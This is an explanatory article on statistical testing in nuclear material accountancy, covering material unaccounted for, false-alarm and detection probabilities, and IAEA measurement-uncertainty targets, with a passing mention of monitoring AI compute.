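# False-alarm probabilities in nuclear material accountancy, and their use for monitoring AI compute

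## What nuclear material accountancy measures

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for plutonium, uranium and thorium. A plant's operator records what comes in and what goes out, and periodically stops to measure what is there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, then examine the difference between the books and the measurement. In a plant that handles material as liquid, gas or powder, there is practically always a difference, because no measurement is exact. Any rule for deciding which differences to investigate will sometimes raise an alarm when nobody took anything and sometimes miss a real removal. The IAEA assigns a probability to each error. Checks on other declared quantities, such as the computing power used for AI, are subject to the same two errors when the instruments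 are imperfect.

### What the inspectors verify

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. Countries that join it as non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors, or separates plutonium from spent fuel, can also supply a bomb programme. The treaty therefore requires these states to accept safeguards, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its glossary as the technical means by which it verifies that states are keeping their commitments.

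Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA published the model text in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, and specialists know it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agreement is comprehensive because it covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The state runs its own accounting system, and the agency verifies the system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

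The stated objective of safeguards is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear ...", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to show that anyone was building a bomb.

Under the model text, accountancy is the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance (mostly seals and cameras) complement it. From the beginning, the agency's technical result for each accounting area has had to state how much material is unaccounted for over a specific period and give a margin of error, which the text calls "the limits of accuracy" of that amount.

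In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA said it visited over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

Material accountancy is only one part of IAEA safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA also looks for undeclared production at declared sites and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Inspectors use a material balance mainly to check whether declared material is still where the state says it is. A state could run a secret plant on undeclared uranium while the balances at its declared sites showed no sign of missing material.

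### Striking a balance

A nuclear material account covers a defined area between two dates. This material balance area is all or part of a plant, with its boundary drawn so that the operator can determine the quantity of material in every transfer across it and, when necessary, the quantity inside. Most facilities form a single area, but for a plant that makes reactor fuel, the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) suggests that separate areas for the feed store, the process line and the product store may work better. This keeps the large stocks in the two stores out of the process line's balance, making that balance more sensitive to problems on the line.

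The dates are those of two successive physical inventories, when the operator lists and measures, or estimates from measurements, everything on hand. The time between them is the material balance period, commonly about a year. At its end the operator closes the balance with this equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The book inventory, PB + X − Y, is the amount that ought to be there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus PE, the amount the operator found.

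A hypothetical process line that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 62.4 kg of plutonium. Over the year 410.0 kg arrive as powder, 402.1 kg leave in finished fuel and 3.2 kg leave in measured waste, so Y is 405.3 kg. At the end of the year the operator stops the line and measures 65.9 kg.

Book inventory = 62.4 + 410.0 − 405.3 = 67.1 kg

MUF = 67.1 − 65.9 = 1.2 kg

*MUF and SigmaMUF*, a Sandia National Laboratories guide to the lab's accountancy software, expresses this balance as inputs minus outputs minus the change in inventory. Here that gives 410.0 − 405.3 − 3.5, which is again 1.2 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, while a negative MUF is an apparent gain, meaning that the operator found more material than the books allow for. An apparent gain can easily occur even when no one has secretly added plutonium.

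Some facilities should have no MUF. At most reactors the material stays in fuel assemblies, which are separate, identifiable objects that can be accounted for by counting them and checking that they are intact. If 157 assemblies should be in the building and the inspector finds 156, scale error cannot explain the difference. In such an area, the IAEA treats any nonzero MUF as a sign of a problem that needs investigation, such as an accounting mistake.

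Bulk-handling facilities include plants that convert, enrich and reprocess nuclear material and plants that make it into fuel. Powders and solutions can't be counted, so the operator has to weigh the material or measure its volume, take a sample, and use the sample to work out how much plutonium or uranium the whole contains. Each step adds some error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where the operator can often only estimate it. An honest plant that recorded every flow would have a MUF of zero if its measurements were perfect, but in practice the balance "will always be non-zero, even under normal operating conditions", according to Sandia National Laboratories.

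The IAEA's handbook compares nuclear material accountancy with financial accounting, while warning of "vast differences". The comparison holds better for a reactor than for a reprocessing plant, where the operator has to estimate both sides of the ledger and cannot count them as a cashier counts money.

It follows that MUF mixes two things which the balance alone cannot separate:

MUF = material really missing + net measurement error

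The 1.2 kg on the invented line could be all error, with no plutonium missing. It could also be 8 kg missing and errors that happened to add up to −6.8 kg. Even a MUF of exactly zero would be compatible with a loss that the errors cancelled. The IAEA accordingly says in its handbook that MUF is not in itself an indication of diversion, but does estimate how much might have been available for it. (All of this assumes honest records. An operator who falsifies them can make the balance come out at any figure, and inspectors need their own measurements to catch that.)

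### How much matters, and how soon

Whether a loss matters depends first on its size, which the IAEA measures in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of a given material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, because it includes an allowance for the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture.

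| Material | Significant quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three materials can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, and the rest cannot, so the figures in the lower rows are much larger. For enriched uranium, a significant quantity is measured by the mass of the isotope uranium-235 alone. The IAEA estimates, for example, that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the US and Israeli attacks (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between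 ten and eleven significant quantities.

As of June 2026, Iran had not told the agency how much of this uranium survived or where it was. In the equation's terms, there was a book inventory but no ending physical inventory to compare it with, so nobody could calculate the balance. In a statement to the agency's board, the EU noted with concern that in 2025 the agency could draw no safeguards conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. No statistical test can solve this problem, because accountancy requires access to the material.

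The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each form of material into the metal components of a bomb, and calls this the conversion time. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take seven to ten days. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and fresh mixtures and scrap, would take one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and uranium below 20% enrichment three to twelve months. These estimates deliberately assume that the diverter is well prepared, with all the necessary plants in place, the processes tested with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon finished. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

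Diversion can be abrupt or protracted. In an abrupt diversion, somebody removes a significant quantity in a single action. A smaller removal can also count as abrupt if it is a large fraction of the declared inventory. In a protracted diversion, somebody repeatedly removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the material balance period. On the invented process line, a protracted diversion of 8 kg would mean removing about 22 grams a day for a year, roughly 2% of the plutonium passing through, which is too little to make any single day's figures look odd.

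An annual balance suits protracted diversion because it adds up all the small losses, but it can detect abrupt diversion too late. Someone who takes 8 kg of plutonium oxide the week after an inventory could have metal components within the month, and the operator would not close the balance for another eleven months. The agency's inspection goals therefore have a quantity part, which concerns the loss of one significant quantity or more over the whole balance period, and a timeliness part, which concerns abrupt diversion. To meet the timeliness part, inspectors also verify inventories between the annual ones.

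### False alarms and missed diversions

Suppose a grocer sells rice loose from a sack. The scale is a few grams out at every sale, so at the end of an ordinary month the sack may be half a kilo lighter or heavier than the receipts imply. This month it is 400 grams light. The assistant may have been taking rice home, or the scale's errors may explain the shortfall. The grocer decides to question the assistant whenever the shortfall passes a fixed limit. If the limit is 200 grams, the grocer will question an honest assistant several times a year. If it is two kilos, the grocer will almost never question an honest assistant, but will also almost never question one who takes a kilo every month. Raising the limit makes it less likely that the grocer questions an honest assistant but more likely that the grocer misses a theft, and lowering it does the reverse. The grocer can reduce both mistakes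 only by buying a more accurate scale.

In nuclear accountancy, the false-alarm probability is the probability that the statistical analysis indicates missing material when no one has diverted any. The IAEA sets the alarm threshold by choosing this probability before running the test. It generally keeps the probability small, and its glossary gives 1% as an example. The detection probability is the probability that the test raises an alarm when someone has diverted a stated amount, such as one significant quantity. The probability of a missed detection is one minus the detection probability, or 10% for a test that would detect an 8 kg loss 90% of the time.

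A detection probability is meaningful only for a stated amount of missing material, because a test that nearly always detects the loss of 20 kg may rarely detect the loss of 2 kg. A false-alarm probability needs no amount, because it is the probability of an alarm when nothing is missing. A false-alarm probability of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of alarms are real. If 500 areas with nothing missing each closed one balance a year under such a test, about five would set off an alarm each year, and all of those alarms would be false.

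Moving the threshold to make one of the two errors rarer makes the other more common, because a balance with nothing missing and one with material missing can produce the same number. If a balance with nothing missing were closed thousands of times, with fresh measurement errors each time, the results would form a bell curve centred on zero. With 8 kg missing, the curve would have the same shape but be centred on 8 kg. If the errors rarely exceed 1 kg, the two curves hardly overlap, and a threshold of 4 kg separates them almost perfectly. If errors of 5 kg are common, the curves overlap heavily, and a MUF of 4 kg could easily have come from either. Raising the threshold to 6 kg would cause fewer false alarms, but more of the balances with 8 kg missing would then fall below it and pass.

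Sandia National Laboratories illustrates the point with two pairs of such curves. The distance between the centres is the same in both pairs, but the curves in the second are narrower, so they overlap less. Narrower curves represent more precise measurements, which let an inspector reduce false alarms and missed diversions at the same time. The only other way to reduce both is to settle for detecting only larger losses. We can't tell whether the 1.2 kg on the invented process line is alarming without knowing how widely the balance would vary if nothing had been diverted.

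## How one material balance is tested

To judge the 1.2 kg on the invented process line, an inspector needs σ_MUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. It sets the width of the bell curve around zero, so if nothing is missing, about two-thirds of balances fall within one σ_MUF of zero and about 95% within two. The operator and the IAEA calculate σ_MUF from the errors of the plant's individual measurements. On the invented line, it is 2.43 kg.

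### The threshold

The test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing is missing and MUF averages zero. The statistical volume of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) also assumes that MUF follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known standard deviation. These assumptions determine the whole curve before anyone looks at the year's result.

The inspector next chooses the false-alarm probability, α, and looks up the value that a standard normal variable, with mean zero and standard deviation one, exceeds with exactly that probability. This value is z(1−α). It is 1.645 for an α of 5% and 2.326 for an α of 1%. Multiplying by σ_MUF turns it into kilograms:

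alarm threshold = z(1−α) × σ_MUF

For the invented line, the threshold at 5% is 1.645 × 2.43 = 4.00 kg. The MUF of 1.2 kg is well below this, so there is no alarm. At 1% the threshold would be 5.65 kg, so a MUF of 4.5 kg would raise an alarm at 5% but not at 1%. The inspector has to choose α before seeing the data, because choosing it afterwards could allow either result. The manual gives the same calculation for a plant making mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The plant's σ_MUF is 3.276 kg, and at 5% the inspector rejects the null hypothesis if MUF exceeds 5.389 kg.

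A MUF above the threshold is "statistically significant", meaning that measurement errors of the expected size would seldom produce it by themselves. The test cannot distinguish between stolen plutonium, a drum of waste that a clerk failed to book, and powder that built up unmeasured inside a glovebox.

This version of the test is one-sided. Only a large positive MUF raises an alarm because, according to the manual, only a loss points to diversion. A large apparent gain still deserves attention, since it suggests that the measurement system is malfunctioning. A two-sided test sets a limit on each side of zero. The IAEA's glossary gives the customary limits as 0 ± 2σ_MUF or 0 ± 3σ_MUF, depending on the false-alarm probability wanted. When no material is missing, a balance falls outside the 2σ limits 4.6% of the time and outside the 3σ limits 0.27% of the time. Half of those alarms are apparent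 gains, so counting only losses gives false-alarm probabilities of 2.3% (one balance in 44) and 0.13% (one in about 740).

Practitioners often state the alarm threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation without giving the false-alarm probability. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, describe a system that alarms when the balance exceeds k standard deviations, "with k in the 2-to-3 range". A one-sided test at k = 2 gives about 17 times as many false alarms as one at k = 3.

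### The probability of detecting a loss

Now let somebody remove an amount M and leave the loss to pass as measurement error, which specialists call diversion into MUF. The bell curve is then centred on M. The test raises an alarm if MUF exceeds z(1−α) × σ_MUF. Subtracting M from both sides and dividing by σ_MUF restates this condition: a standard normal variable has to exceed z(1−α) − M/σ_MUF. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the probability of that is

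detection probability = Φ(M/σ_MUF − z(1−α))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Setting M to zero gives back α, as it should.

The IAEA's manual applies the formula to a loss of 3 kg, or 0.916 standard deviations, at the mixed-oxide plant. The detection probability is Φ(0.916 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.729) = 0.233, so the test would miss the loss more than three times in four.

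If M equals the threshold, the formula gives Φ(0), which is 50%. It is tempting to think of the threshold as the smallest loss that the test can detect, but a loss of exactly that size escapes half the time, whenever the errors happen to pull MUF downwards. To be fairly sure of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by a margin that covers those errors too. For a detection probability of 95%, the margin is another 1.645 standard deviations. If α is 5%, the two parts are equal:

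M = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ_MUF = 3.29 × σ_MUF

Detecting 8 kg on these terms requires a σ_MUF of no more than 8/3.29 = 2.43 kg, the figure chosen for the invented line. Reducing α to 1% while keeping 95% detection raises the factor from 3.29 to 3.97, so the plant would have to reduce σ_MUF to 2.01 kg. With a 3σ limit, it would have to reduce it to 1.72 kg. A two-sided test at 5% has a higher threshold on the loss side, 1.96σ_MUF, and with σ_MUF at 2.43 kg it would detect the 8 kg about 91% of the time.

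The IAEA once used the factor 3.29 to calculate a plant's "expected accountancy capability", according to Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The agency multiplied 3.29 by the relative measurement uncertainty and by the plutonium throughput between inventories. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Assuming 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, Miller got 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

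The alarm threshold in Miller's example would be about 123 kg, and a MUF above it would be significant at the 5% level. A loss of 246 kg, twice the threshold, would push MUF over it 95 times in 100. Lyman says that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before one could conclude with 95% certainty that it had occurred, which is not quite what the formula means. Even so, the test is little use for small losses. Miller's figures imply a σ_MUF of about 75 kg, so the probability of detecting the loss of 8 kg is 6.2%, barely more than the 5% probability of an alarm with nothing missing.

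### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

The table applies the detection formula to a loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity of plutonium, with a one-sided test. The alarm threshold is in brackets.

| σ_MUF | α = 5% | α = 1% | 3σ limit (α = 0.13%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.43 kg | 95% (4.0 kg) | 83% (5.7 kg) | 61% (7.3 kg) |
| 4 kg | 64% (6.6 kg) | 37% (9.3 kg) | 16% (12.0 kg) |
| 8 kg | 26% (13.2 kg) | 9% (18.6 kg) | 2% (24.0 kg) |

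Across each row, the measurements stay the same and only the threshold changes. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes the 8 kg more likely to go undetected. In a plant with a σ_MUF of 4 kg, going from an α of 5% to a 3σ limit cuts false alarms from one balance in 20 to one in about 740, and raises the probability of failing to detect the 8 kg from 36% to 84%.

Better measurement can both reduce false alarms and improve detection. If a plant halves its σ_MUF from 8 kg to 4 kg and tightens α from 5% to 1%, it has a fifth as many false alarms, and its chance of detecting an 8 kg loss rises from 26% to 37%. A plant with a σ_MUF of 2.43 kg and an alarm limit of 3σ detects that loss almost as often as one with a σ_MUF of 4 kg and an α of 5%, and its false alarms are 37 times rarer.

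Wherever the detection probability is below 50%, the threshold is higher than the 8 kg the inspector is looking for. In the bottom right-hand cell the threshold is 24 kg, so someone who took 8 kg would set off the alarm only if measurement errors added at least another 16 kg to the apparent loss. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks*, state that if the false-alarm probability is held constant, the detection probability falls towards it as σ_MUF grows. At that limit, an inspector would do as well by ignoring the balance and picking 5% of plants at random.

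Because the threshold is a multiple of σ_MUF, an operator who measures badly gets a more lenient test. The 1982 manual limits this by comparing each plant's σ_MUF with an international standard for that type of plant. If the plant's σ_MUF is larger, the inspector is to base the test on the standard and inform the state that the measurements fall short of it. For example, if the standard were 2.43 kg and the true σ_MUF 4 kg, the threshold for a nominal false-alarm probability of 5% would be 4.0 kg instead of 6.6 kg. The test would then detect a loss of 8 kg 84% of the time, but the real false-alarm probability would be 16%. Under this rule, the operator bears the burden of poor measurement through extra investigations.

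For a single normally distributed MUF with a known standard deviation, no test with the same false-alarm probability detects a given loss more often than this one. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. More data from inside the process may help, but those data have errors of their own. Shoman and Burr examined neural networks trained to predict a process's output from its measured input, so that the prediction can be compared with the measured output. Such networks need a lot of training data, which would probably have to come from several measurement campaigns, each with its own systematic error. Because the pooled data vary more than data from one campaign, Shoman and Burr concluded that networks of this design must perform worse than the traditional tests.

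### When MUF is below the threshold

Material may be missing even when there is no alarm. In an example from the IAEA's manual, the operator of the mixed-oxide plant reports a MUF of 4.212 kg, which raises no alarm because it is below the 5% threshold of 5.389 kg. The manual then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the amount actually missing. With a σ_MUF of 3.276 kg, the observed MUF plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a range from −2.2 kg to 10.6 kg. This range includes both zero and the goal quantity of 8 kg, and the manual concludes that "little definitive can be said" about either.

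Sandia National Laboratories suggests comparing the heights of the two bell curves to see how well a balance separates the two cases. At 4.212 kg, the curve centred on 8 kg is about 1.2 times as high as the curve centred on zero. So this MUF, which passes the test, is slightly more likely to occur with 8 kg missing than with nothing missing, and it gives the inspector no reason to feel safer. A diversion may still be improbable, because its probability also depends on how likely it was before the balance was taken, and in most plants it was presumably very unlikely.

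Under other conditions a pass is strong evidence. On the invented line, where σ_MUF is 2.43 kg, a MUF of 1.2 kg gives a 95% interval from −3.6 kg to 6.0 kg. This excludes a loss of 8 kg, and the MUF is about 44 times as likely if nothing is missing as if 8 kg is missing. If σ_MUF were 8 kg, the same MUF would give an interval from −14.5 kg to 16.9 kg, which includes a loss of two significant quantities, and it would be only 1.4 times as likely if nothing were missing as if 8 kg were. Both plants pass, and an official summary that recorded only the pass would hide the difference between them, which an inspector can show by reporting the interval alongside the decision.

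Even on the more precise line, passing the test does not rule out a small loss. The 5% test would miss a theft of 2 kg over the year about four times in five.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Everything so far assumes that MUF is normally distributed. Burr and colleagues justify this by the central limit theorem, which is roughly that the sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the separate errors. A year's balance in a busy plant does combine many measurements, but the argument is weaker if a few errors dominate. If one miscalibrated scale weighs all the feed, its error enters every weighing, and the distribution of MUF depends largely on the distribution of that one error, which need not be normal.

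Departures from the normal distribution matter most in the tails, where the thresholds are. A 3σ limit gives a 0.13% false-alarm probability on the loss side only if that tail is as thin as the normal curve's. If only the standard deviation is known, the false-alarm probability could be as high as 10%. Real measurement errors are probably nowhere near that bad, but confirming a rate of one in 740 by counting alarms would take a very long record of balances with no real loss, and a plant that closes one balance a year will never have such a record.

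Inspectors can test for normality on the individual items that make up the balance. The IAEA's manual recommends the W-test for up to 50 values, where a low score suggests that the data are not normal. In its example, an inspector weighs and analyses 19 cans of uranium oxide powder and subtracts each result from the operator's figure. The differences score 0.925, above the critical value of 0.863 at the 1% significance level, so the inspector does not reject normality. This is weak support for normality, because a test on 19 values would reveal only a gross departure from it. The manual also notes that a failed test might be a sign of clumsy falsification.

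The other two assumptions can also be wrong. According to the IAEA's glossary, evaluators traditionally treat the estimated σ_MUF as the true value. If the estimate is too low, the false-alarm probability is higher than stated. The curve may also not be centred on zero. If nobody has taken anything but powder equal to one σ_MUF settles unmeasured in the equipment during the year, a test with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5% has a 26% probability of raising an alarm.

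σ_MUF covers only measurement error, not mistakes in the records. If a clerk writes 21.0 kg for a can that the scale showed as 20.1 kg, the formula doesn't account for the difference. In another of the manual's worked examples, inspectors at a uranium fuel plant check just under 1,000 items and find 16 recording mistakes. Extrapolating to the unchecked items, the manual estimates the net effect on MUF at −212 kg of uranium, with a standard deviation of 184 kg, so the true effect could be zero. The plant's σ_MUF from measurement error is 212 kg, so the mistakes add almost as much uncertainty as all the measurements together. The manual warns that where mistakes have a much larger effect than measurement error, evaluating MUF may be meaningless until the operator improves the bookkeeping.

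## Where the measurement uncertainty comes from

So far we have taken the σ_MUF of 2.43 kg for the invented process line as given. In a real plant, someone has to calculate it from the errors of scales, tank gauges and laboratory instruments. The errors that affect it most are often not the ones that look largest.

### From one can to a whole balance

The operator calculates the amount of plutonium in a can of oxide by multiplying the weight of the powder by the fraction of plutonium that a laboratory finds in a sample. For a tank of solution, the operator uses volume and density instead of weight. Enriched uranium also requires a measurement of the share of uranium-235.

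Each measurement has its own relative error. If these errors are small and independent, the relative error of the product is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the scale contributes 0.03%, the sampling 0.1% and the analysis 0.2%. The amount of plutonium in the can is then uncertain by 0.23%, and a perfect scale would reduce that only to 0.22%.

The material balance adds and subtracts many such amounts. Here it is the errors in kilograms that combine, again as squares, and an amount that the operator subtracts adds as much uncertainty as one that the operator adds. These figures would produce the σ_MUF of the invented line:

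| Part of the balance | Plutonium | Relative error | Error | Error squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powder received | 410.0 kg | 0.4% | 1.64 kg | 2.69 |
| Finished fuel | 402.1 kg | 0.4% | 1.61 kg | 2.59 |
| Waste | 3.2 kg | 20% | 0.64 kg | 0.41 |
| Beginning inventory | 62.4 kg | 0.5% | 0.31 kg | 0.10 |
| Ending inventory | 65.9 kg | 0.5% | 0.33 kg | 0.11 |

The squared errors add up to 5.9 kg², so σ_MUF is 2.43 kg. The incoming powder and the finished fuel account for about nine-tenths of that sum. Measuring both inventories perfectly would reduce σ_MUF only to 2.38 kg, whereas halving the error on the incoming powder would reduce it to 1.97 kg. The waste contains less than 1% of the plutonium that leaves the line, but it adds more uncertainty than the two inventories combined.

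Adding the squares is correct only if the errors are independent. If an operator measures both inventories with the same instruments, the same calibration error may affect both. Most of it then cancels, because the balance adds one inventory and subtracts the other. The formula in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the shared part of the inventory error only to the change in inventory. On the invented line the inventory grew by 3.5 kg, so a shared error of 0.5% would come to less than 20 grams. Errors in measuring the powder and the finished fuel do not cancel in this way if the operator measures them by different methods.

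### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose a much larger plant receives 100 batches a year, each containing 80 kg of plutonium. Each batch measurement has a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5%. The random error is independent for each measurement, so some results are too high and others too low. The systematic error comes from a source that all the measurements share, such as a calibration, and shifts every result in the same direction.

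The random error is 0.8 kg per batch. Because the errors partly cancel, the total grows with the square root of the number of batches:

random error of the total = √100 × 0.8 = 8 kg

The systematic error is only 0.4 kg per batch, but nothing cancels:

systematic error of the total = 100 × 0.4 = 40 kg

Together they come to √(8² + 40²), or about 41 kg. Bonner and colleagues note that, in general, the variance of a sum of n measurements is n²σ_S² + nσ_R², where σ_S is the systematic and σ_R the random standard deviation of one measurement. With enough batches, the systematic term is always larger than the random term.

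Suppose the operator now measures every batch twice with the same instrument. The random error of the total falls from 8 kg to 5.7 kg, but the systematic error stays at 40 kg, so the combined figure drops only from 40.8 to 40.4 kg. Recalibrating the instrument every three months instead would help far more. Each calibration error would then affect only 25 batches, and if the four errors were independent, the combined figure would fall to about 22 kg. The errors would not be independent if the laboratory used the same faulty reference standard every time.

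σ_MUF depends on how much of the measurement error is random and how much is systematic, so it can't be calculated from the overall error alone. In this example, the overall error of one measurement is 1.12%. The year's total would be uncertain by 9 kg if all of that error were random, and by 89 kg if all of it were systematic.

When specialists met in 2010 to revise the IAEA's reference values for measurement errors, some questioned why the IAEA listed two uncertainties. They followed the general guide that most laboratories use, which gives each result one overall uncertainty. The specialists who evaluate material balances replied that they needed the two figures separately. The group kept both and added a column for the total. Specialists from both sides later showed in a joint paper, *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis*, that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent.

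### What accuracy the IAEA expects

The IAEA has two sets of benchmarks, one for whole plants and one for single measurements. For whole plants, the IAEA lists the relative uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a balance under normal conditions:

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
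| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Multiplying the percentage by the plant's throughput gives an expected σ_MUF, which serves as the benchmark. The invented line makes plutonium fuel and receives 410 kg a year, so its benchmark is 2.05 kg. Its actual σ_MUF of 2.43 kg is slightly worse. An inspector who followed the 1982 manual's rule for such plants would therefore set the 5% threshold at 3.4 kg instead of 4.0 kg. The MUF of 1.2 kg is below both thresholds.

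The IAEA set these percentages in the 1970s from operating experience and has not revised them since, according to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). They can still serve as an outer limit for a balance area, but they cannot show whether a particular laboratory is analysing a particular material well.

The International Target Values fill that gap. A European association of safeguards researchers drew up the first such list in 1979, for chemical analysis only. The IAEA issued its own list in 1993, adding weighing, volume measurement and radiation counting, and revised it in 2000 and 2010. The current edition dates from September 2022. The agency used to wait about ten years between revisions, but *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a new process in which a network of more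 than 100 experts can update or add values whenever needed.

A target value is a level of measurement error that an ordinary plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should be able to achieve under normal conditions. It is neither a legal requirement nor the best achievable in an ideal laboratory. IAEA analysts first estimate the values from a database of more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which the operator and an inspector measured the same item. Because the data come from real inspections, they include errors whose causes nobody has identified. Outside experts then review the estimates and, where there are too few pairs, propose a provisional value from experiments or from knowledge of the technique.

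Some examples from the IAEA's current edition:

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight up to 20 kg, electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Volume in the input tank of a new, large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Volume in the input tank of an older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| Plutonium fraction of oxide, by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
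| Plutonium in dissolved spent fuel, by X-rays | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.94% |
| Isotope ratio of low-enriched uranium, by mass spectrometry | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Plutonium oxide in a waste drum, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

The agency lists sampling error separately from the analytical figures. It is 0.1% for plutonium oxide but 10% for dirty scrap, because two samples of scrap from the same container can differ so much. Even if a laboratory analysed its scrap sample almost perfectly, its estimate for the whole container could still be off by 10%.

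### Hold-up, scrap and waste

Hold-up is the plutonium or uranium that remains in equipment, pipes and filters after shutdown, and it is often the hardest material in a plant to measure. Operators recover some of it when they change filters and clean equipment. The rest, such as material plated onto the walls of fixed pipes, may come out only when they dismantle the plant.

If the operator leaves hold-up out of the physical inventory, it appears as a loss in MUF. The IAEA therefore requires operators to declare it. They mostly estimate it from models of the equipment, with larger errors than normal accountancy measurements have, so declaring the hold-up replaces an apparent loss with a wider σ_MUF. For plutonium inside glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it through fixed gloves), the target values put the total error of neutron counting at 11.2%. If the invented line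 ended its year with another 20 kg in its glove boxes, that error would be 2.2 kg and would raise σ_MUF from 2.43 to 3.3 kg. The 5% test would then detect a loss of 8 kg 78% of the time instead of 95%. This is why the agency wants operators to clean out as much as they can before an inventory. (At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium left in the equipment caused a dispute that took years to settle.)

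Scrap is rejected material that the operator can recycle. Clean scrap is fairly easy to measure. In dirty scrap, moisture and other light elements give off extra neutrons when the plutonium irradiates them, which distorts the neutron count. Lyman cites press reports from the mid-1990s that the Tokai site held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, much of it impure. For heavily contaminated scrap, the counter that Los Alamos National Laboratory had built for the purpose was uncertain by 10 to 50%. Even at 10%, the error on 150 kg is 15 kg. At the detection and false-alarm probabilities that gave the factor of 3.29, inspectors could therefore be confident of detecting only a loss of six significant quantities or more.

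The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap chemically, which would make it uniform enough to sample, and in 1998 the operator agreed to a five-year programme. Measurement has probably also improved. The agency now lists a total error of 5.1% for dirty mixed-oxide scrap measured with the same type of counter, although the error may be larger for the worst material. At 5.1%, the error on 150 kg would still be almost one significant quantity.

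Waste is material that nobody expects to recover. In a reprocessing plant it includes highly radioactive liquid and cladding hulls, the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel. In 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the reactors had supposedly sent it. Japan later attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste and 12 kg to hulls. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, and the target values support this doubt. Sampling highly radioactive liquid waste has a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 5%, and laboratory analysis adds further error. An 8% error in the 106 kg would amount to one significant quantity of plutonium.

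The 2022 edition also lacks values where they are most needed. In its table for measuring total mass by gamma rays, the rows for hold-up, filters, scrap drums and waste drums are blank.

### How well anyone knows the errors

Calculating σ_MUF requires an error figure for every instrument, and these figures are themselves estimates. Analysts can predict an instrument's error by working through the physics of each measurement step. But inspectors often use portable detectors in plants where conditions vary, on items that differ from those used for calibration. Real errors can then exceed the predicted ones. Bonner and colleagues call this gap "dark uncertainty". A σ_MUF based on such predictions is likely to be too small.

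The alternative is to estimate the errors from past inspections in which the operator and the inspector measured the same items. Random error makes the differences between their results vary within an inspection, while systematic error makes the average difference shift from one inspection to the next. The method's weakness is that each inspection gives only one value of the systematic error, however many items the inspector measures.

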